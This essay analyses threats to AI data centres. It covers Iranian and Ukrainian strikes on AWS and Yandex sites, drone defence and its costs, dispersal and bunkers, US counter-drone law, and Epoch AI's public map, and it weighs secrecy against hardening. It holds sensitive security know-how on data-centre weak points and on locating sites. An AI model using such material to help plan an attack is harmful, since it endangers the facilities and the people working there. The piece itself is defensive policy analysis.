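Spreading computing capacity across several sites limits the damage from each hit. If ten sites had 500 megawatts each, a campaign that reached three of them would knock out 1.5 gigawatts and leave 3.5 running. But all ten would still be within range of the same enemy, so the country would be no less likely to be attacked. Ten sites also need ten sets of guards and power connections, and they are less useful for training one very large model. Dispersal is a better fit for computing used mostly to answer users' questions.

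On 16 September the Russian business agency Prime, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had paused its plans to lease a huge data centre in the UAE after the damage to similar sites. Days earlier, OpenAI had told Reuters that it was making "good progress" on infrastructure there. Both could be true if the building work was going well but OpenAI had not yet committed to the lease. OpenAI could also be using a pause to bargain over who pays for insurance and thicker walls.

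OpenAI has not left the country. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reported in November that the company had signed several agreements in Abu Dhabi, and that funds from the region were discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. OpenAI has a strong reason to stay on good terms with its hosts if it wants that money, but the agreements don't show that the lease is back on. Construction has continued regardless. By 8 December the campus had two finished buildings with a combined capacity of 200 megawatts (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*), or 4 per cent of the original plan.

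### Which work belongs in the Gulf

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (August 2026) argues that the useful question is which computing work can go to which country, and on what conditions. Inference benefits from being near its users because answers arrive faster, while training can happen almost anywhere. The paper's greatest concern is sites that develop frontier models, because so much value is concentrated in one building and a large training cluster is slow to replace. It also points out that no agreement with a host government can guarantee a building's physical safety.

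The American think tank has only just started its project and plans to publish its framework over the following nine months. Google's charitable arm funds the work, and Google has data centres in the Gulf, so readers may want to look closely at what the later papers recommend. The distinction between inference and training sites is sound, and the AWS case supports it. If a company loses an inference site but has spare chips elsewhere, its users mostly just get slower answers, whereas losing a training site could delay its next model by months.

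A data centre's customers can also make it a target. Brookings reports that, according to Iranian state media, the Revolutionary Guards targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. The Guards may have made up that reason afterwards. Even so, a developer that sells to the Pentagon, or rents space beside a company that does, should assume that an enemy has noticed.

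The Gulf states have a good case for continuing to build data centres. They want economies that can last after oil, and G42's chief executive says the UAE could export AI services, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. The Gulf states offer cheap energy, quick permits and plenty of capital, while in the United States grid connections can take years and some counties have stopped approving data centres. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for access to Nvidia's chips.

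Their own citizens and companies need computing too. A bank in Abu Dhabi that has to keep its records in the country needs a data centre there, regardless of what neighbouring countries do. Combs (2026), in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*, quotes a view expressed at a June forum that major companies "aren't going to walk away" from Gulf investment. The article appeared in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, but Amazon's behaviour so far supports this view. It has promised to keep serving both countries, and it can afford to rebuild, having committed $220 billion to infrastructure this year, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

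This is a strong argument for data centres that serve the Gulf, as long as they keep copies well outside it, but a weaker one for training frontier models there. Cheap power and fast permits are worth a lot to a developer that is short of chips, and a year's head start might justify the risk of a strike. But the developer would need to account for the possible loss of the cluster, and it probably couldn't insure most of that loss.

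## Ukraine's strikes on Yandex, and defence against attack from the air

Seven months after Iran hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, Ukraine attacked data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company that runs the country's main search engine, a popular taxi app and a large cloud business. Yandex is also one of Russia's two leading AI developers, alongside Sberbank, the country's largest bank. In four nights, drones reached three of Yandex's six Russian data centres and shut two of them down completely, even though Russia had extensive air defences and had been at war for more than four and a half years.

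### Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir

The first strike, on the night of 7–8 October 2026, started a fire in Sasovo, a town southeast of Moscow, and stopped all work at the site. The data centre occupies part of a machine-tool factory. Antoniuk (2026), in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*, reported that the factory had been under British sanctions since 2024 for its links with Russia's defence industry, and that at first nobody could tell whether Ukraine had aimed at the factory or the data centre. The later strikes make the data centre the more likely target, but a company choosing a site should still consider its neighbours.

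The following night, drones hit Yandex's largest site, at Kaluga. Yandex said the drones had "completely disabled" several modules (Meduza, 2026, *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out*), but the rest of the site survived. The third strike, on the night of 10–11 October, shut down a data centre at Vladimir, east of Moscow. The three sites have a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*).

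OSW's *Centra danych w Rosji* (2026), an analysis from a Polish think tank, lists later strikes on 14 October against a Sberbank data centre at Balakovo and on 18 October against a site near St Petersburg that serves VK, Russia's largest social network. Both companies said their services were running normally.

Kyiv called the strikes on Yandex retaliation, and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, told reporters, "We always respond in kind." Russia had begun hitting Ukrainian data centres in September, claiming that the centres supported Ukraine's armed forces, and had damaged at least six by the end of the month. A strike on 23 September disrupted fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. A commercial operator can do little to avoid being attacked for supporting an army or in retaliation, because an army may be among its customers without its knowledge, and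 retaliation doesn't depend on what the company has done.

### Drills for losing one site out of six

Yandex's customers lost access to taxis, food delivery, email and payments, and in some homes the voice assistant and the devices it controls stopped working. Meduza (2026) reported that services on servers rented from Yandex also stopped working, including some run by retailers, banks and news sites, and a glucose-monitoring service for people with diabetes. "All my money’s on Yandex, so I have no money for food," one user complained. People in Central Asia, Armenia, Belarus and Serbia also had trouble.

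After the first strike, Yandex moved Sasovo's work to its other sites but warned that customers might not be able to start new machines. After the third strike, its cloud went into emergency mode. An analyst quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* took this to mean that the company had run out of spare capacity.

Yandex regularly ran drills in which it switched off one of the six data centres and moved the load to the other five, according to BBC reporting that Meduza cites. If the six were equal, each remaining site would have to carry 20 per cent more than usual after the loss of one site and 50 per cent more after the loss of two. In October two sites were gone, and one of the remaining four was the damaged site at Kaluga.

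The distance between the three sites didn't protect them much. They are more than 200 kilometres apart, at least twice the maximum spacing of Amazon's availability zones, but all were within range of the same drones. Yandex advised customers to arrange backup capacity with its rivals Selectel, K2Cloud and VK Cloud, but a week later drones hit the site that serves VK.

Yandex also changed its terms of service that weekend to exclude liability for drone strikes, so customers who expected compensation for a long outage may get none.

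### Three supercomputers and their chips

Yandex trains its AI models on three supercomputers, and all of them were in the buildings that Ukraine hit. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were at Sasovo and Galushkin was at Vladimir. In the days after the strikes, Yandex didn't say whether the supercomputers had survived.

Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reports that four computing specialists who spoke to the science news site T-invariant were convinced the damage was serious, because a fire could ruin machines that the flames never reached. Yandex's sites save electricity by cooling the racks with filtered outside air, and in a fire the same fans can draw in soot. Soot conducts electricity, and the contacts on a modern circuit board are so close together that a few particles can cause a short circuit. Combustion products also corrode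 the metal. Liquid cooling gives better protection, but Yandex had only announced its introduction that summer.

The four estimated that cleaning would take months and that replacing the chips could take years. The mechanism is plausible, but nothing suggests that they had inspected the machines, and the damage would depend heavily on how good the filters were and how quickly somebody stopped the fans.

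The chips are Nvidia A100s, a model from 2020. Yandex's published specifications for the three machines add up to fewer than 3,800 of them, while frontier developers train on tens of thousands of newer ones. A few hundred modern servers could replace them all, but Western sanctions and export controls stop Nvidia and its dealers from selling those servers to Russia. The IT expert Mikhail Klimarev told Reuters that equipment still gets in through indirect routes, at a high cost, if the buyer finds a seller who isn't afraid of sanctions. That report, in KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, also explains that Chinese chips are only a partial answer because most AI software is written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A Sberbank executive called Nvidia's hold on it an even greater problem than buying the chips.

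According to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026), a shortage of chips and electricity was already holding Russian AI back before the strikes. The damage from a strike depends partly on whether the victim can buy replacements, and an American developer that lost the same machines could probably replace them within months.

### The state of repairs

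Yandex restored most of the data within about a month. On 10 November it said that it had restored access to 97 per cent of the affected cloud data and that the other 3 per cent was permanently lost, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026). The company blamed the loss on critical equipment damage and on customers' lack of backups. Customers who had switched on automatic backups lost no data.

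Yandex copied ordinary stored files to several sites, but under its rules anyone who rented a virtual machine (a share of a server that behaves like a separate computer) was responsible for backing it up themselves or paying for a separate service. Yandex has now turned backups on by default, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026), which suggests that it no longer thinks it wise to leave the choice to customers. The 3 per cent is an average over all the data, so a small firm with one virtual machine and no backup may have lost everything.

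The buildings will take longer to repair. A source in the industry told the newspaper Kommersant that replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive, and other companies thought it would be nearly impossible to buy servers in any quantity before the end of 2026, as reported in The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones could take* (2026). Yandex said in October that it could not give a date for the repairs. Later that month it withdrew its financial forecasts for the year, which had included revenue growth of about 20 per cent, according to Meduza's *Yandex withdraws annual revenue forecast after Ukrainian strikes on data centers* (2026).

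### What protected the sites

It is not publicly known whether the three data centres had any air defences. Russia's Defence Ministry said that on the night of the Sasovo fire it had intercepted drones over several regions, including Ryazan, where Sasovo is. That may well be true despite the fire, because a force can shoot down most of the drones in an attack and still lose the building they were aimed at.

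After the third strike, Maksut Shadayev, the digital development minister, said that his ministry and the Defence Ministry were discussing how to protect Yandex's sites. This is the clearest hint that the sites had no air-defence batteries of their own, because otherwise the discussion would probably have been about why those had failed. It was also clear after 8 October that Yandex was a target, yet two more of its data centres burned or shut down within three days. Either nobody moved defences there in time, or the defences weren't enough.

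Some Russian commentators thought Sberbank had done better. The military blogger Alexander Kots called its Balakovo site a great example of how owners can protect their assets. The only evidence is that Sberbank reported no disruption, which could have other explanations. Sberbank may have had enough spare capacity elsewhere, and the supercomputer planned for Balakovo isn't due to start operating until 2027. The bank also had a reason to play down any damage, because a decree that President Putin signed in August lets the state take over the administration of poorly protected facilities.

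### Cheap drones and expensive buildings

Ukraine has not said which drones it used. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that the FP-1, a long-range drone that Ukraine builds in large numbers, cost about $55,000. If an FP-1 destroyed a single $500,000 Nvidia server, the owner would lose about nine times what the drone cost.

Defending with the best missiles makes the imbalance worse. In September 2025 the US Army ordered 1,970 of its most advanced Patriot interceptors for $9.8 billion, or about $5 million each including related equipment. Twenty FP-1 drones would cost an attacker $1.1 million, while firing one interceptor at each would cost the defender about $100 million.

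A $5 million missile is worth firing to save a $2 billion data centre, whatever the drone cost. These ratios, which are popular in articles about drones, therefore don't settle whether to fire. Defence is difficult mainly because the attacker can send another twenty drones next week, armies want their Patriots for ballistic missiles, and the defender has to cover every site the attacker might pick.

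Air defences may also let some drones through. If twenty drones attack a site and its defences have a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others, the chance of stopping all twenty is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. On average, two get through. If the defences stop 99 per cent of drones, the chance of stopping all twenty rises to 82 per cent. Real defences may do worse, because a crew that can handle five drones arriving an hour apart may not manage five at once. Even two drones could badly damage a data centre, because its electronics are delicate and its fans can draw in smoke.

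### Interceptors and jammers

Ukrainian manufacturers sell cheaper interceptors, small drones that ram larger ones or explode beside them. Each costs a few thousand dollars, far less than its target. The makers report high success rates, but they choose which results to publish. Interceptor drones can't stop ballistic missiles, and they need radar to find the target and trained people to operate them. Keeping a crew of four on duty day and night takes at least 17 full-time staff per site. Commercial data centres don't seem to have such crews, though officials in the United Arab Emirates are considering air defences for their AI campus.

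Jamming drowns out the radio signals that a drone uses to receive commands or find its position. It is cheap and works well against an ordinary commercial drone flown by someone outside the fence, but a military drone that can navigate without those signals keeps flying. Jamming also affects the neighbours' phones and any aircraft nearby, and possibly the data centre itself, because many operators set their clocks by navigation satellites. Kommersant's sources say some Russian data centres have started buying anti-drone equipment, but the reports contain no details of what kind.

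### Roofs, fire walls and bunkers

A screen or cage can set off a small drone a few metres short of its target, and a concrete roof stops fragments and lighter warheads. Neither reliably stops a heavy warhead, a missile or several hits in the same place. Ukraine has protected transformers at many substations with concrete shelters and baskets of stone. Russian data centre operators are now strengthening protection of their outdoor equipment. They expect to pass the cost on to customers but have given no figures.

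Data centres are hard to armour because many are light, warehouse-like buildings whose roofs can't carry much extra weight. Those cooled the way Yandex's are also need large openings for air. An owner can build a shelter around one transformer fairly quickly, but adding a blast-resistant roof to a working hall may mean emptying it first.

Dividing a site into separate modules limits what each drone destroys, though it doesn't stop any drones. Kaluga is weak evidence that division helps. It lost several modules and kept the rest, while Sasovo and Vladimir stopped altogether, but nobody has published how many drones hit each site. Each module needs its own fire walls and air intake to keep out fire and soot. OSW reports that the strikes also damaged the sites' power supplies, so each module needs its own power to keep running. Fire walls add little to the price of a new building, but the longer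 cables between modules are a drawback for AI training.

Burying servers protects them much better. Meduza's first report on the strikes, *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*, describes data centres as defenceless against drones, except for those in former Cold War shelters. The best-known example is Pionen in Stockholm, which the internet company Bahnhof runs under some 30 metres of granite. Ukrainian officials say they are also moving equipment underground.

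An underground AI data centre still has to get rid of its heat. A 100-megawatt site that warms its cooling water by 10 degrees must pump about 2.4 tonnes of water every second, and that water normally releases its heat through cooling equipment on the surface. The power lines, entrances and fibre-optic cables come up to the surface as well. An attacker who can't reach the servers can therefore still stop them, but the owner then has to replace coolers and transformers rather than thousands of chips. That would have been much better for Yandex, which can't easily buy chips. An old bunker is too small for a frontier training cluster, though, and excavating a new one would add a lot to the cost and probably years to the schedule. Few developers would accept that delay unless a war looked likely.

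### More sites, or better-defended ones

ServerNews reports that Yandex is dispersing its cloud across new, independent sites in the Russian regions. The online retailer Wildberries did much the same with its stock after Ukrainian strikes on its big warehouses.

The three sites averaged about 38 megawatts. If Yandex had spread the same 115 megawatts over 23 sites of 5 megawatts each, it would have lost 15 of them to three successful strikes. The attacker could still destroy everything but would need nearly eight times as many successful strikes, each with its own planning and risk of failure. Twenty-three small sites are suitable for running maps, email and chatbots, but not for training a large model.

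Dispersal also makes air defence harder. One battery can cover one large site, but nobody will station a battery at each of 23 small sites. An operator therefore has to decide whether to rely on dispersal or air defence. For cloud services dispersal looks like the better choice, because it still helps after the defences have failed. A training cluster has to be concentrated, so it needs either air defences or a location that the enemy can't reach.

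All of this requires spare capacity. Stan (2026) reports in *Ordinul dat de Putin după ce dronele ucrainene au început să lovească* that Putin has ordered the owners of private data centres to reserve 10 per cent of their capacity to keep the country's IT infrastructure running. If every site runs at 90 per cent, the reserve exactly covers the loss of a tenth of the country's capacity. In practice it will cover less, because a bank's software can't move to another company's servers overnight without preparation.

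### Who may bring down a drone

A company can build roofs, fire walls and spare sites itself, but in the United States it generally can't lawfully operate jammers or interceptors. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, and destroying one can be a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Communications law bans jammers. In 2020 the Justice Department and three other federal bodies warned private owners that even using some detection equipment might break surveillance laws if the equipment reads the signals between a drone and its pilot. Ordinary radar and cameras carry much less legal risk.

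For years Congress exempted only the federal Departments of Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security. In December 2025 the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the annual defence bill, extended the exemption to state and local police and prison authorities, who can now bring down threatening drones after federal training, using approved equipment. Private guards are still not exempt, so the owner of a data centre can now call the local police as well as federal agencies but can't bring down a drone without them.

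The police may not arrive in time. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers the last five kilometres in 100 seconds. Unless trained officers with the right equipment are already on site, calling the police mostly helps to identify the attacker afterwards. A frontier developer could ask the police to station such a team at its largest site and offer to pay for it. That seems reasonable for a $2 billion building during a period of serious threats, but excessive at other times.

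There are good reasons for keeping private companies out of this. Whoever fires has to be sure that the target isn't an air ambulance, and the wreckage may land on somebody's house. Voters can't remove a company that makes such a mistake. But the law was written for drones over stadiums and prisons, and a police team trained for those would be of little use against twenty long-range drones carrying explosives. Stopping them takes a national radar network, fighter aircraft, missiles and the authority to use them over other people's land, which only a state has. Most such drones can't reach the United States, so the more immediate danger to American sites is a small drone launched from a few streets away.

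A state that protects a site will also expect a say in how the site is run. One expert told the Russian broadcaster Business FM that the Defence Ministry has its own ways of doing things, which data-centre owners might not like (BFM.ru, *«У Минобороны специфические подходы, владельцам ЦОД может не понравиться»*, 2026). The ministry also has to defend refineries, power stations and ports, all of which Ukraine has attacked, so any air-defence battery it sends to Vladimir has to come from somewhere else.

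## A public map of AI data centres, and the case for and against secrecy

Someone attacking with a small drone from a few streets away still has to know which building to target, and many of the largest AI data centres are now on a public map. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks the growth of AI, launched the map in November 2025 as the Frontier Data Centers Hub. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher there, said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that a public resource seemed good because insiders have a lot of proprietary data about AI that many other people lack. Everything in the hub is free, including satellite images that Epoch commissioned itself (Epoch AI, 2025).

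The first version of Epoch AI's map covered 13 American sites with about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By September 2026 the map covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In late November Epoch AI listed 96 sites in several countries, with a combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, well above New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. Its latest estimate of the share is 46 per cent, but the 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 30 to 79, so the map may leave out most of the world's AI computing power or only about a fifth of it.

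### How Epoch finds and measures a site

Epoch AI usually finds the data centres on its map through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts, according to its *Methodology*. It learnt from the New York Times, for example, that Amazon was building in Mississippi. Its staff then searched satellite images of the county for newly cleared land and compared the new buildings with a known Amazon site in Indiana. Sometimes one site leads to another, as when staff studying a Meta data centre in Ohio came across new ones belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

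In a satellite image, large cooling units, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation usually distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. The cooling units also indicate how much power the computers use, since they have to remove it as heat. Epoch counts the units, estimates the capacity of each from its type and the number and size of its fans, and calculates

power for computing = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

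where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two fans each gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit for the same building stated the water flow, which converts to about 212.

That was an unusually good match. Epoch expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. It once mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin that was far too small to use that much power.

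Permits fill in much of what the images can't show. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, which gives the number and size of the generators. The application often includes the owner's name, the address, the planned number of buildings and even blueprints. All this can be online before construction begins.

Neither source shows what happens inside. Epoch usually has to infer the type of chip from who owns the building and when it opened. It often can't tell which AI company rents the computers or how many it uses. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't work on them. Epoch also expects to miss many sites under 100 megawatts. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz gave similar reasons in 2024 when they argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power. The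 Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* defends the images as a check on construction and a rough guide to capacity. Its author, who had worked on Epoch's map, concedes that images are poorly suited to finding a site from scratch.

The method also works in a country that publishes much less than the United States. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Chinese AI site in Inner Mongolia from the first land clearing in 2023 to an estimated 170 megawatts in August 2026. The rooftop fans looked blurred in the pictures, as moving objects do, which helped Epoch conclude that buildings were running. Epoch also used a local government notice about completed construction to help estimate when the next building would open.

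### What companies and councils keep quiet

Amazon has tried harder than most to keep its locations private. It ran some sites through companies with other names, such as VaData and Vandalay Industries. In October 2018 WikiLeaks published an internal Amazon document from 2015 that listed the company's data centres and the buildings it rented, and put them all on a map. Data Center Dynamics counted 38 facilities in northern Virginia. According to TechSpot's *Wikileaks dumps Amazon data center locations for all to see*, the document also contained contact names, phone numbers and notes on the access rules at individual sites. In late 2023 Amazon's chatbot, Q, began leaking locations too.

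A more common form of secrecy is the non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which a developer asks local officials to sign before it will discuss a project. Two researchers who surveyed 31 data-centre projects in Virginia found NDAs in at least 25, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). In Rapides Parish, Louisiana, at least five state senators, the parish assessor and the entire board that negotiated the deal signed NDAs for a 300-megawatt campus, which appeared in the documents as "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel". The Minnesota Star Tribune's *NDAs, code names and shell companies* (2025) found similar practices in Minnesota. Officials there knew about some proposals for months or years while telling residents little or nothing, according to Route Fifty's *Want an AI data center in your city?* (2025).

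Public-records laws also let governments withhold some information about data centres. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and many states also exempt security plans. An exemption is easy to defend for a plan that shows where guards stand, but a company that claims the same protection for its water consumption is mostly protecting its bargaining position.

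The NDAs also serve mainly legal and commercial purposes rather than security. The chief executive of Applied Digital, the developer in Rapides Parish, said his company used them chiefly because of securities law. News of a new campus can move the share price, and officials who have signed are less likely to break insider-trading rules by accident. A state official said Louisiana needed them to compete for investment. None of the officials or executives whom Michigan Public quotes mentioned sabotage. The Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026) adds that secrecy helps developers get better deals on land and subsidies and make locations compete against each other.

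An NDA is also poorly timed to protect a data centre, because it hides the site while the land is still a field. By the time the site holds anything worth attacking, the company has usually announced the project and the neighbours have watched it being built.

### The argument against relying on secrecy

Kerckhoffs wanted ciphers that stayed safe when the enemy knew how they worked, and the same idea applied to large data centres gives this argument:

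1. Owners can't hide a large AI data centre.
2. Attackers who are able to destroy one are also able to find it.
3. Once a location is public, nobody can make it secret again.
4. So secrecy adds little protection, and the money belongs in hardening.

How hard a data centre is to hide depends on its size. The gigawatt sites that Epoch has followed took between one and 3.6 years to build to full size, and hundreds of builders, drivers and suppliers know about a project like that. Scher and Thiergart (2024) calculated in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. They thought a government could probably hide a cluster this small, since about 500 data centres worldwide already drew more than 10 megawatts.

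Twenty hidden clusters of that size would hold 100,000 chips. Training one model across them would be slower and more expensive. A government that badly wanted secrecy might pay, say, 30 per cent extra, but a company racing its competitors probably wouldn't. So far, developers have preferred enormous sites that anyone can see.

#### What was public before the strikes

The wars in the Gulf and Ukraine are the best test of whether capable attackers can find their targets. Amazon had announced its cloud regions in Bahrain and the Emirates but not the addresses of the buildings, and the WikiLeaks list was too old to include them. It isn't clear how Iran found the sites. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the strikes in the Emirates as highly likely to have been deliberate, given that Iran had hit other Gulf targets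 with some precision and that a data centre is a large target.

An Iranian news agency published a list of technology sites as targets, most of them chosen for their AI or cloud work, according to Euronews (2026). The list appeared after the first strikes, so it isn't evidence of what was public before them. The April video threatening OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi is better evidence. The Next Web (2026) says the video opened with a blurred satellite view of the desert, then cut to sharp night footage of the campus with the caption "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google."

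Ukraine may not have needed spies to target Yandex. The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026) found that Yandex itself had called Kaluga its most powerful Russian data centre and had released an image of the design. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026) reported on the day of the first strike that the factory in Sasovo housed two of the company's supercomputers. A newspaper could hardly have learnt that in a few hours unless the information was already circulating.

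The two wars therefore support the argument in different ways. Secrecy was hardly tried in Russia, whereas Amazon kept the addresses in the Gulf secret and Iran still found the buildings.

Weaker attackers no longer need a spy satellite to locate data centres. When Seth Pendley planned to bomb an Amazon data centre in 2021, he already had a list of addresses and had drawn a map of one site, according to the Justice Department's *Texas Man Pleads Guilty to Plotting to Attack Data Centers*. WikiLeaks had published its list online more than two years earlier, though the department's account does not connect the two lists.

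#### Leaks and money

The WikiLeaks case mostly supports the claim that a location can't become secret again. Amazon could change the phone numbers and access rules in the document within days, but it couldn't move 38 buildings. However, the list was three years old when it appeared and included none of the regions Amazon had opened since, so a company that keeps building regains some secrecy as a leaked list goes out of date.

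The conclusion about money is the weakest step in the argument. A plain sign and a few hours of a lawyer's time cost almost nothing, so a company that stopped hiding its sites would have hardly any more to spend on walls. A stronger objection to secrecy is that managers who believe nobody knows where the building is may put off paying for a fence, a spare transformer and a second site.

Secrecy can also be useful even when it eventually fails. An attacker who has to search for a target may give up, or may ask questions that alert the police. A few months of obscurity can protect a site until its guards and cameras are in place. Even when a site's location is known, its operator can still conceal which hall holds the most important chips.

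### When finding the target matters

A small model shows where these replies work. Suppose that an attacker acts when

p × V > S + A,

where p is the chance of success, V is what success is worth to the attacker, S is the cost of finding the target and A is the cost of attacking it. The numbers below are invented, and V is always 100.

| Attacker and target | p × V | S + A | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
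| Lone attacker, location hidden | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 4 + 3 = 7 | No |
| Lone attacker, location on a public map | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 0 + 3 = 3 | Yes |
| State, ordinary site | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 0.5 + 10 = 10.5 | Yes |
| State, hardened site | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.5 + 20 = 20.5 | No |

Secrecy deters the lone attacker, because his expected gain is so small that a few extra units of effort outweigh it. It would deter a state only if finding the site took more than 70 units of effort, and it will never take that much for a government with its own satellites.

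The lone attacker is also easy to deter without secrecy. If the location is on a public map, an attack is worthwhile to them only if its chance of success is above 3 per cent. Better doors or quicker guards that cut that chance from 5 to 2 per cent would deter them just as hiding the building would, and would still work if the location leaked.

Hardening deters the state far more by lowering the chance of success than by raising the cost of the attack. If it only doubled the cost to 20, the state would still expect to gain 80 for a total cost of 20.5. If it only cut the chance of success to 0.1, the expected gain would fall to 10 and the total cost would be 10.5, just enough to deter the state.

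Hiding the contents of a site can in theory have the same effect. Suppose only one of eight identical halls holds what the state wants to destroy. If the state can hit only one hall and has to guess which, its chance of success falls from 0.8 to 0.1, and the attack is no longer worth 10.5. But if hitting all eight only doubles the cost of the attack to 20, the state will do that and gain 80. Ukraine sent drones to three Yandex sites in four nights, so a state already at war may not find the extra strikes very expensive.

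#### What the model leaves out

If the right-hand side included the fear of prison or retaliation, the model might predict that a state at peace would not attack an ordinary site. The model also assumes that attackers weigh gains against costs and judge their chances correctly, but some don't.

The model also has only one target. If hardening deters an attacker from one site, they may go to a neighbouring one, in which case it protects the owner but not the industry. A map also makes it easier to find all the sites on it at once.

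The argument's biggest omission is the cost of defence. Cutting an intruder's chance of success from 5 to 2 per cent might take a few more guards, while protecting a site against missiles might mean putting it under a mountain. The argument for spending the money on hardening clearly holds for intruders, but a company worried about missiles may do better to spend it on another site in a safer country.

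### Which secrets are worth keeping

"Secrecy" covers several kinds of information, and companies shouldn't treat them all alike. The location of a large site is the hardest to hide, so a company should plan as if every attacker knows it.

A building's layout is already partly public. Permit applications may contain blueprints, and satellite pictures taken before the roof goes on can suggest how many rows of racks are planned. A planning office has good reason to publish a building's height, noise and emissions, but it can usually assess those without publishing the internal floor plan. The local fire brigade needs that plan in case of a fire, so a company cannot safely keep the interior secret from everyone.

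Guard rosters and alarm settings are much more worth keeping secret, because the company can easily change them if they leak and the public gains nothing from seeing them. The contact names and access notes in Amazon's leaked document belong in this group.

Hiding which computers do what is also worthwhile. Outsiders often can't tell which developer rents a given hall, and a developer can move some of its work elsewhere if they find out. Secrecy may also make a site less likely to be attacked, since Iranian state media justified the strike on the Bahrain site by citing its alleged military customers. But tenants are hard to keep secret because investors want to know who they are and developers like to show off their largest sites. Elon Musk, for example, has posted several times about the sites that train his company's models.

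Home addresses need secrecy most, because a company can't guard every home and moving house is slow and expensive. Voters don't need to know where an engineer lives to judge a data centre. The man charged with attacking Sam Altman's home was allegedly carrying a list of addresses. In the United States, such a list can be compiled from property records, which are often public, and from data brokers, who sell addresses cheaply. A company can pay for a service that asks brokers to delete its staff's details, but the requests have to be repeated because the brokers collect the details again. The service should cover all staff, including junior engineers.

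By the same reasoning, Epoch could publish a little less. A version that gave each site's town and capacity but left out the annotated close-ups would still serve most researchers and investors. It would slow a lone attacker only slightly, since the close-ups are available elsewhere for a modest price, and it would make no difference to a state. It would also be less useful to people who live next to a site.

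### What the neighbours lose

The Federation of American Scientists reports that Musk's company xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. In April 2025, aerial photographs taken to check the number showed 35. After residents complained, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and an image from October showed 12, within the 15 it was by then allowed to keep permanently.

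Satellite images can also show when a company exaggerates its progress. Khazna, an Emirati data-centre builder, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of a new site were complete. The Federation found an image taken 18 days earlier that showed unfinished foundations, and the frame still looked incomplete in August. An investor or government that relied on the press release would have expected the site to open much too early.

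NDAs prevent this kind of check while residents could still influence the project. In Boyce, the small Louisiana town next to the Project Lightning site, people heard rumours in late 2025, but officials told them the details were confidential. The board approved the deal in April 2026 after little public discussion. At a town hall in June, the audience booed after officials and company representatives said an environmental study had found a negligible impact, then admitted that outsiders would not be allowed to read it.

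Officials in West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, instead refused to sign NDAs for a $10 billion data centre and put the power and water agreements, the land appraisals and the final contract on the parish website. Residents still worry about noise and water, but they know the terms of the deal. The developer went ahead anyway, which makes it doubtful that such projects need to keep their terms secret.

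Lawmakers in more than a dozen states introduced bills against data-centre NDAs, but by late August 2026 only Delaware's legislature had passed a transparency measure, according to *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026). That month Pennsylvania's governor banned the agreements in the agencies he oversees. The AI Now Institute's *Ban Nondisclosure Agreements (NDAs) in Economic Development* describes a compromise in Pima County, Arizona, where NDAs expire 90 days before any public vote and the county must then disclose all the details. Developers can still negotiate in private before then, and residents have time to read the result. The county would still be wise to withhold the guard plans, because residents don't need them to vote on a tax break.

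### Checking an international agreement

If governments ever agree to limit AI training, each will want to check that the others are complying, and secret data centres would make that harder. Satellite images are useful here because nobody needs permission to take them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has its own team of image analysts. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar role for images in future AI agreements.

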